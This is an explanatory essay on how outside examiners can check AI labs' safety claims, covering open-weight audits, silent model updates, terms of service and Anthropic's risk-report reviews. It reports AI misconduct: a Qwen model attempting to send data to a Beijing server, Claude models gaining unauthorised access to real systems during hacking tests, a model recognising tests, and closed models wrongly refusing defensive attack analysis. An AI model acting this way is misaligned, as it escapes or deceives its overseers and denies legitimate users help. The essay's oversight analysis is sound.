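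Xiao and Aranguri then repeated the preference training with changes to the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total. Removing those pairs cut harmful answers to 2.9%, and swapping their "better" and "worse" labels instead cut harmful answers to 1.7%. This is strong evidence about the cause, although it covers one behaviour and 120 test prompts. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30.

With the weights alone, an examiner could have discovered the behaviour by luck, but could not have found the bad labels or shown that correcting them helped. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because they knew of no other recent, competitive family of models that came with the data, code and intermediate versions they needed. The choice is now a little wider. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares the Allen Institute's newer models with other fully open ones, including Switzerland's Apertus and Stanford's Marin. The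 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 did better overall than the 70-billion-weight Apertus.

There seems to be no reliable count of how much safety research uses open-weight models, though Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys showing that closed models are common in research and in many cases becoming more so. Some kinds of study need the weights, but it is unclear how many researchers do them.

### What examiners cannot learn from the weights

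A model's files sometimes show which model it was built on. Rakuten AI 3.0 was launched as Japan's largest model, with some government funding. People who inspected its configuration files found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. But the files do not list the books and websites a developer used. They also contain only the version the developer chose to release, so a downloader can't tell whether it trained five others and discarded them because they behaved deceptively or scored badly.

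A case from October 2026 shows how much this can matter. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, asked Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to send a short piece of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. A service handling 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 a week.

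Cohere competes with Alibaba. Critics argued that some of Cohere's follow-up tests had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command. Cohere replied that the original attempt had no such help, and published its logs with a script for repeating the test. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, other companies then reproduced the findings. They thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate backdoor, but could not rule out a backdoor.

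The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports a plausible explanation, which is that Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on the company's own servers. Alibaba could probably confirm or rule this out by checking those environments. Outsiders could repeat the behaviour because they had the weights, but they could not see the environments.

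People who examine an open-weight model usually cannot see the developer's safety tests. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese labs withhold the details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, from various developers. For six of them, the developer had described how it selected or filtered the training data, sometimes in only a sentence. Developers generally did not report whether the safeguards could survive tampering.

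No one fully knows how people use a model after downloading it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. Download counts measure use poorly, because a company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, and a student may download it ten times and never run it.

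### The dispute over releasing weights

The main argument against releasing weights is that a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a downloaded model or make sure that every copy gets a safety update, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Misuse is also harder to detect. Because Anthropic runs the service, it was recently able to ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have found out about such use.

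Users can also remove the safeguards and share the altered model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a Hugging Face search for the usual name for such models finds more than 8,000.

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The technology industry responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July, according to Lichtenberg (2026). CBS News later reported more than 70 companies, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

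The letter concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that more people can find and fix flaws in open models, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers earlier that month, closed models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

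This is an advantage, although closed labs could provide some of it by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position three days after it. Amodei opposes a ban, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals. But he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders. In biology, for example, an attacker might make a virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute.

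Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed labs benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, and that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks suspect them of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. But many of the letter's signatories sell chips or cloud computing, so free models are good for their business.

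Amodei has the better argument about timing. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a hosted model because the developer can change it after something goes wrong. A model with open weights can't be withdrawn once someone has demonstrated the harm. But Amodei acknowledges that his proposal would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

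### Precautions before release

Meta's report on Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, gives an example of testing before release. Meta compared the model with three open-weight models that were already available, reasoning that a release adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this added danger "marginal" risk.

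| Hacking test | Code World Model | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench tasks solved, out of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private tasks solved, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta concluded from these and similar tests in biology and chemistry that the release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. That seems reasonable for this model, although the tests are too small to detect modest differences. With 40 tasks, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Comparison with existing models is also a weak general rule, because one careless release would allow every other developer to release a model just as dangerous.

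Meta's tests also left out the most obvious form of misuse, retraining the model to remove its safeguards or make it more dangerous. Meta assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, but a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already altered. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Meta acknowledged the gap and said it intended to test for such retraining in future.

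As a precaution, Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. To measure the effect, the company compared the model with a similar version trained without the precaution, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That is a good method, and it showed that the precaution lowered the model's score on Moonshot's hacking test by 9.5 points. But K3.1 Pro still scored 81%, up from the previous model's 33%, so the precaution prevented only about a sixth of the rise that would otherwise have occurred.

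Moonshot said that better general coding data had also made the model better at hacking. A model that can find and fix a security flaw has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, found that K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on its hacking tests and did not refuse any of the questions. Moonshot had said that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it could argue that it kept to this, since Anthropic's Mythos 5 still scored three points higher on an important benchmark. That margin is narrow, given that Moonshot cannot withdraw the weights after releasing them.

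### Do the findings apply to closed models?

The strongest models are closed, so examiners have the best access to weaker models. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK's AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. In December 2026, Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* still described Chinese models as consistently months behind. Fully open models are weaker still. On mathematics and coding, Olmo 3 was a few points behind the strong open-weight models of its time, which were themselves behind the best closed ones.

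A few months matter a lot if the behaviour in question appears only in more capable models. We can learn little about Mythos 5.2, which considered the possibility that it was in a test in 96% of cases, from a small model that never notices it is in one. Closed products also have filters that a downloaded model lacks, so a request that succeeds on the downloaded model may fail on the closed product.

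Findings about training methods are more likely to carry over, because labs use similar methods. Any lab that lets one model grade the answers used to train another could end up with bad labels like those Xiao and Aranguri found in OLMo 2. A closed lab could search its own data for them with little effort, but outsiders would have to trust the result it reported.

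## Checking a closed lab's report against the model it serves

The system card for a closed model describes tests of particular versions, while customers get whatever version the lab is running that day. To check the card, an examiner has to find out which version the lab tested, find it in the API, confirm that the tested and served versions are the same, repeat the test, and watch for later changes. None of the nine developers in the main study of this problem gives her a way to confirm that the versions match, and she may be unable to complete other steps too.

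A lab can change a hosted model without renaming it. It can train the weights further, or store them less precisely to save money. It can also edit the system prompt (hidden instructions given to the model before the user's message), adjust the filters, or send some requests to a cheaper model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the developer does not publicly link it to a named version and date.

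### The Silent Updates study

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 study covered nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covered seven hosts, which are companies such as Amazon and Together AI that sell access to models, mostly models made by other developers. The scorecard had 29 questions on version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, the retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatability and outside monitoring. Another four questions applied only to hosts. Most developers could earn up to 37 points.

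One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. The researchers searched for counterexamples whenever all nine developers scored zero on a question, so those zeros are more reliable than the totals, which depend on many small judgements.

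OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta came last with 8, though its API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. The average was 16.4, or 44% of the maximum. The individual answers will matter more to an examiner than these totals.

| Step | What the examiner needs from the developer | Developers that provide it, out of 9 |
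|---|---|---|
| Read the results | Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Find the tested version | The exact API name of the snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| Find it in the API | Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| | A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| | A list of the snapshots that general names currently point to | 2 |
| Confirm the match | A way to check that the version served is the one tested | 0 |
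| Watch for changes | A record of changes in existing models' behaviour | 3 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| | Notice of changes that affect safety | 2 |
| Do any of this lawfully | Terms of service that clearly allow benchmarking | 3 |

Six of the nine developers publish safety comparisons between successive versions of their models, and six document substantial new testing for major releases. But outsiders can't connect these results to the product.

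### Which version did the lab test?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for several variants, including `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card does not state which snapshots produced the scores.

Suppose the examiner sends similar prompts to `gpt-5-2025-08-07` and gets worse results than OpenAI reported. OpenAI's figures could be wrong, or OpenAI could have tested a different version. OpenAI could show which version it tested by naming the snapshot on the card. The examiner also can't determine which rules applied during OpenAI's tests, because the company's usage policy covers the whole service instead of a particular snapshot. All nine developers write their content policies this way.

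Anthropic comes closest to doing this. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have referred to fixed snapshots, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. That is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the examiner cannot reproduce those scores with the public model. Abraham and Bucknall gave Anthropic only partial credit.

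Published scores can also change, which is another reason to keep a dated copy of the card. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's scores after its launch in September 2026 and went on changing others.

### Finding the version in the API

Many API names are aliases, general names that the developer can point at a new model. DeepSeek has offered `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and over 19 months the name covered ten documented releases. A company could have tested `deepseek-chat`, built a product on it and never changed the code, and its customers would still have ended up using a very different model.

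DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, so a careful customer could have followed them. Aliases also let customers get improvements without rewriting their software. But a researcher who writes only "we tested `deepseek-chat`" has not told readers which model she tested. She should use a fixed snapshot if there is one, and otherwise give the date of every test.

The model behind a chatbot is harder to identify than one served through an API. Seven of the nine developers have a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot it is running. Only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its change log for developers.

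*Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this and other obstacles caused a study of health advice to fail. The researchers wanted to find out whether chatbots answer people differently depending on where they live, what they believe and their social circumstances. They invented patients and turned questionnaires about attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into long conversations. The chatbots gave stable answers to simple factual questions, but those answers could hide a tendency to give in to a user who keeps pushing back.

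Gorijavolu and colleagues could not tell whether a chatbot was using a patient's location, cookies, earlier conversations or subscription type, and could not always reset it to a clean state. The API would have been easier to control, but it may lack the memory and other personal features they wanted to study. The paper gives no figures for how much the answers varied, so it is evidence only about these obstacles.

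### The same model from another company

Customers can often get the same model from several companies, which may run it differently. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. A test of harmful requests could therefore give different results on the two services even if the weights were identical.

Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, until 10 September. The extra time may help an examiner who wants to repeat an old test, as long as she allows for any differences in the host's settings.

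Another difference is numerical precision. A host can store each weight with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but may change its answers. A model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 60 at four bits. Together AI discloses that it runs gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4. Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the precision, so outsiders can't tell whether the two services differ in this respect. An examiner who got different scores from them couldn't rule out precision as a cause.

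Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish this information for each model. Six scored three out of four on the scorecard and Fireworks AI scored two, but those totals don't show what each host discloses. An examiner could at least run the downloaded gpt-oss weights at a known precision and compare the answers with Groq's, which she can't do with GPT-5.

### Could a content hash fix the version?

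Even if a lab named the tested snapshot in its card and its API returned the same name with every answer, the examiner would have only the lab's word that the name was accurate. She could not see the weights, the system prompt or the filters.

Abraham and Bucknall found the best existing remedy at Replicate, a host that identifies each version of a model by a content hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an examiner can record the hash with her results and request the same version a year later.

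Abraham and Bucknall argue that the hash lets her verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. This holds for the files the hash covers, but she still relies on Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays. If the files are public, she can download them and calculate the hash herself.

A closed lab could also print a hash in the system card and return it through the API. This would reveal nothing useful about the weights, since nobody can work backwards from the hash to the model. But outsiders could not calculate the hash themselves, so a dishonest lab could return the right one while running something else. The hash would also have to cover the system prompt, filters and routing rules, because a lab can change these without touching the weights. And it would change after harmless edits, such as saving the weights in a new file format, so the lab would have to keep explaining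 new hashes.

Hashes would still be useful. Most mismatches probably come from carelessness or convenience rather than fraud, and a lab that had to match two hashes would notice them. A false hash would also be a specific false statement, which an auditor with access to the lab's systems could expose.

### Repeating the test

An examiner who trusts the version name can try to reproduce the score, but she also needs the lab's prompts, settings and grading rules. Some APIs let her set the temperature to zero or fix the seed for the model's random choices. This makes two runs on the same snapshot more similar, but it doesn't stop the lab from replacing the snapshot between them.

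The software around a model can greatly change its benchmark score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. An outsider who knew only the higher score and used the standard software might conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated its result or had since weakened the model. Both scores are valid, but the one whose setup is closer to a buyer's own is more useful to her.

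Outsiders can also run tests of their own, which don't depend on the lab's disclosures. The testing company Artificial Analysis has a benchmark of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers but lets a model decline to answer. It can therefore measure how often a model guesses when it does not know. Artificial Analysis (2025) calls this the "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

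If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10, its rate is 75%, because it answered wrongly on 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. The share of its answers that are wrong is lower, at 30 out of 90, or 33%. A model can be more accurate than its rivals and still have a high rate. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy on the benchmark and a rate of 88%.

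A hospital that wants a model to respond "I don't know" when it can't correctly answer a question about a drug interaction should therefore look at this rate as well as accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since updated the benchmark to version 1.1, so a hospital comparing rates from different dates should check that the models were tested on the same version. Anyone can also test a model through its API with the subset of questions the company has published.

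Outsiders can also measure what a model costs to use. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and cost about 40% as much per task.

### Watching for later changes

Eight of the nine developers keep a public change log, but most cover new models and prices much better than changes to existing models. Users sometimes notice a change themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people complained about its excessive flattery, but users would probably miss a smaller change.

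Suppose a model refused 5% of ordinary medical questions in January, and an examiner wants to know whether it now refuses 8%. She wants 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. The usual formula gives the number of prompts she needs for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

With only 300 prompts per version, she would detect the rise about a third of the time. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000 prompts per version. A paired comparison usually needs fewer, but she can run one only if she saved the January answers, because she can't generate them again once the lab has withdrawn the old version.

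Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An examiner who tested an unchanged model every week at 95% confidence would still expect two or three a year. She should repeat the test with fresh prompts before accusing anyone.

Confirming a rise does not establish why it happened. The lab may have retrained the model, tightened a filter, edited the system prompt or started sending medical questions to a different model. The cause matters to a hospital because it might avoid a new filter by moving to another host, but could do little about retrained weights.

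Abraham and Bucknall want developers to disclose such changes, and propose three kinds of trigger. A large shift in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documents. Any change to a component such as the system prompt, filters or routing would require a log entry within a set time.

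The component rule looks the most practical, because a lab knows when it has edited a system prompt and doesn't need to agree on a threshold with anyone. Its weakness is that hundreds of trivial entries could make an important one hard to find. The first two rules depend on the choice of test. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a lab could keep its model's behaviour steady on the fixed prompts while it changed on others, and suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some private.

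### What the terms of service forbid

An examiner who sends a thousand harmful requests to a model may be breaking her contract with its developer. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere explicitly forbids using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict building competing products with their services, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could extend to benchmarking.

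The count of six is therefore a cautious reading. A university that publishes a comparison of chatbots is not obviously building a rival to them. Developers also tolerate a lot of benchmarking and sometimes advertise the results. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, for example, quoted praise from the president of the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3. But a developer can stop tolerating it at any time. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

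Some hosts have similar clauses. Together AI, the host that is most open about precision, forbids "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Other clauses restrict what researchers can study. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. OpenAI required its approval for work on national security or intelligence, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Other clauses may affect psychologists who study persuasion or deception. All five companies banned abuse of their platforms, and these bans often covered getting round a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to try to do.

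Davidson and colleagues read the terms but did not interview the people affected by them, so it is unclear how many projects researchers have abandoned or never started.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper by AI researchers and lawyers, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended some researchers' accounts during public-interest research. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved. In the case it does describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator was plagiarising existing images, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars in unrefunded fees.

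### Short-term research access

Several companies offer researchers free or subsidised access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) collected the published terms, as of December 2025, of programmes that African evaluation projects had used. None offered long-term access that renewed automatically. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes were tied to particular projects, and Amazon's credits ran in 12-month cycles. None of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers may publish.

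This may be enough for a single study, but someone watching for drift has to run the same test for years. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of money and computing. If one lapses, the team may not be able to test the next model.

Dependence on a developer can also make researchers cautious. Uhura, another African-language benchmark, tested OpenAI's models partly with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its co-authors worked there. There is no sign that this affected the results, and the team published independently. But a group that has to reapply to a company every year has a reason to hesitate before embarrassing it. Some evaluators get much deeper access through private agreements, but these suit a few specialist organisations better than the many academics who might want to check a claim.

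### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue them, including under American laws on hacking and on breaking digital locks, and to waive any terms of service that forbid the research. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake.

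In return, researchers would have to follow rules like those for people who look for security flaws. They would report problems promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. The protection would cover research on any behaviour that the usage policy normally forbids, such as hate speech or instructions for making weapons, as well as traditional security flaws.

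At the time, Meta and Anthropic had limited safe harbours for security research, but the companies themselves decided who was acting in good faith, which left researchers with little protection from an annoyed company. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance. They also wanted companies to offer an independent appeal to anyone they suspended.

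Under the proposal, a company can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. In some places, it is a crime to generate certain images even for a test, and only a government can make an exception.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the exact scope remained unclear. There seems to be no public record of a major developer adopting both promises in full. Researchers were still asking for such protections in 2026. Davidson and colleagues called for a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms of service, and Gorijavolu and colleagues called for safe harbours for testing health chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall wanted regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking, which a company could not withdraw after a bad result.

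### Why companies restrict testing

The best reason for these restrictions is that a researcher's prompts can look exactly like an attacker's. Someone who asks a model fifty times how to culture a pathogen could be measuring how often it refuses or trying to grow one. If companies exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would say they were researchers too.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so it doesn't help attackers. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for blocking accounts, because the company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows who they are. Advance approval by a university would help. For the most dangerous biology, a company could still reasonably insist on supervised testing. The case for supervision doesn't apply to testing whether a chatbot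 flatters people or admits that it doesn't know something.

Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models by training on the models' answers. They can forbid that directly, without restricting people who only score the answers and publish the results. Rate limits are easier to justify because automated tests use computing power that paying customers need, though a company could raise the limit for approved researchers.

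Labs also have reasons to make changes quietly. They may need to fix a dangerous flaw within hours, and a detailed description of a new filter could help people evade it. Disclosing more would cost money and lead to more audits. But a lab can log the date and the component that changed without explaining how the filter works, then add the details once they are no longer useful to an attacker.

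## Reviewing evidence that a lab will not publish

An outsider with an API key can't find out whether a lab switched off a safety filter last year, or what an unreleased model did during training. The lab has records of both and often has reasonable grounds for not publishing them. Labs commonly compromise by showing the records to an outside reviewer, who tells the public whether the records support the lab's conclusions.

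The lab usually decides which claims the reviewer examines, which documents and people she can see, and how much she may publish. Any of these choices can make the lab look safer than it is, even if nobody lies to her.

### Eleven months with the filters off

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. For misalignment alone, the report makes its case in eight numbered claims and lists several ways the case could be wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

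The most alarming disclosure concerned the classifiers Anthropic runs to block requests for help making biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that these classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often poorly. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received any alerts.

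After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

That is fairly reassuring, but 30 is a small sample. Even if none of the 30 showed misuse, at the usual 95% confidence level, more than 30 of the 378 could still show it. Anthropic also admitted that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

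In February, Anthropic rated the weapons risk from its models "very low". It has since revised that rating to "low", because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The people who wrote the February report didn't know about the problem, and there is no sign that anyone hid it. A reviewer could have checked every sentence against the evidence and still missed it.

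A lab can write a candid 186-page report and still leave out the most important risk because nobody who worked on the report thought of it. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Yet one of the eight claims in its case on misalignment is that its threat modelling is sufficient, and a claim of the same kind had just proved wrong for weapons.

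Anthropic also raised its current misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", a separate change from the correction to February's weapons rating. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain.

Outsiders can help a lab find problems it has missed. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of the models, Mythos Preview, had been available to them without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

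Preparing evidence for a reviewer can be enough to uncover incidents that a lab has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR then found a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

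### Claude's review

The August report includes a review of the draft by Mythos 5, a Claude model. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and begins by disclosing the model's conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models."

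Claude called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, but had three criticisms. One part was more reassuring than the full record supported. A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude argued that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and that the company could have published an abstracted version.

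The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. Anthropic published the report anyway, with the incident still redacted.

The conflict of interest is serious because Mythos 5's praise for the report would be worthless if the model were misaligned in the way the report tries to rule out. The model's criticisms are more useful because they are specific and Anthropic accepted them. But readers can't judge the most important criticism, since they would need to see the incident to decide whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

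### Choosing the scope

A reviewer may cover only part of a risk report. According to METR's publications list, it reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but not the one on chemical and biological weapons. This fits METR's focus on what AI systems can do on their own. But someone told that "METR reviewed the risk report" could easily assume that METR had examined the 133 million exchanges.

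Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of the reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

The lab also decides what counts as dangerous. In August, Anthropic changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may give some attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer asked only to check whether the models had met the new threshold would have to agree that they had not, though she might have found that they met the old one.

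A good reviewer can go beyond the question a lab asks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the reviewer sees

METR's access to private evidence has varied a lot from one review to the next.

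METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with staff. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

The October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much more limited and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in its argument but is unlikely to discover a problem like the missing filters, which the lab's own staff overlooked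 in February.

METR's May 2026 review shows why readers need to know more than whether a reviewer agreed with the lab. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

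METR wrote that, with only the published evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

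Anthropic also gave METR private material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR writes in it that it did not assess whether the company was right to leave that material out of the public report.

### What the reviewer may publish

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and text that would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the redactions, and METR judged them justified on balance. The commercial reason is easier to abuse, because the lab has to weigh its own profits against the public's interest.

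A much harder case came in November 2026, when METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. In a passage quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

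Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a good argument, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. They have to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about AI.

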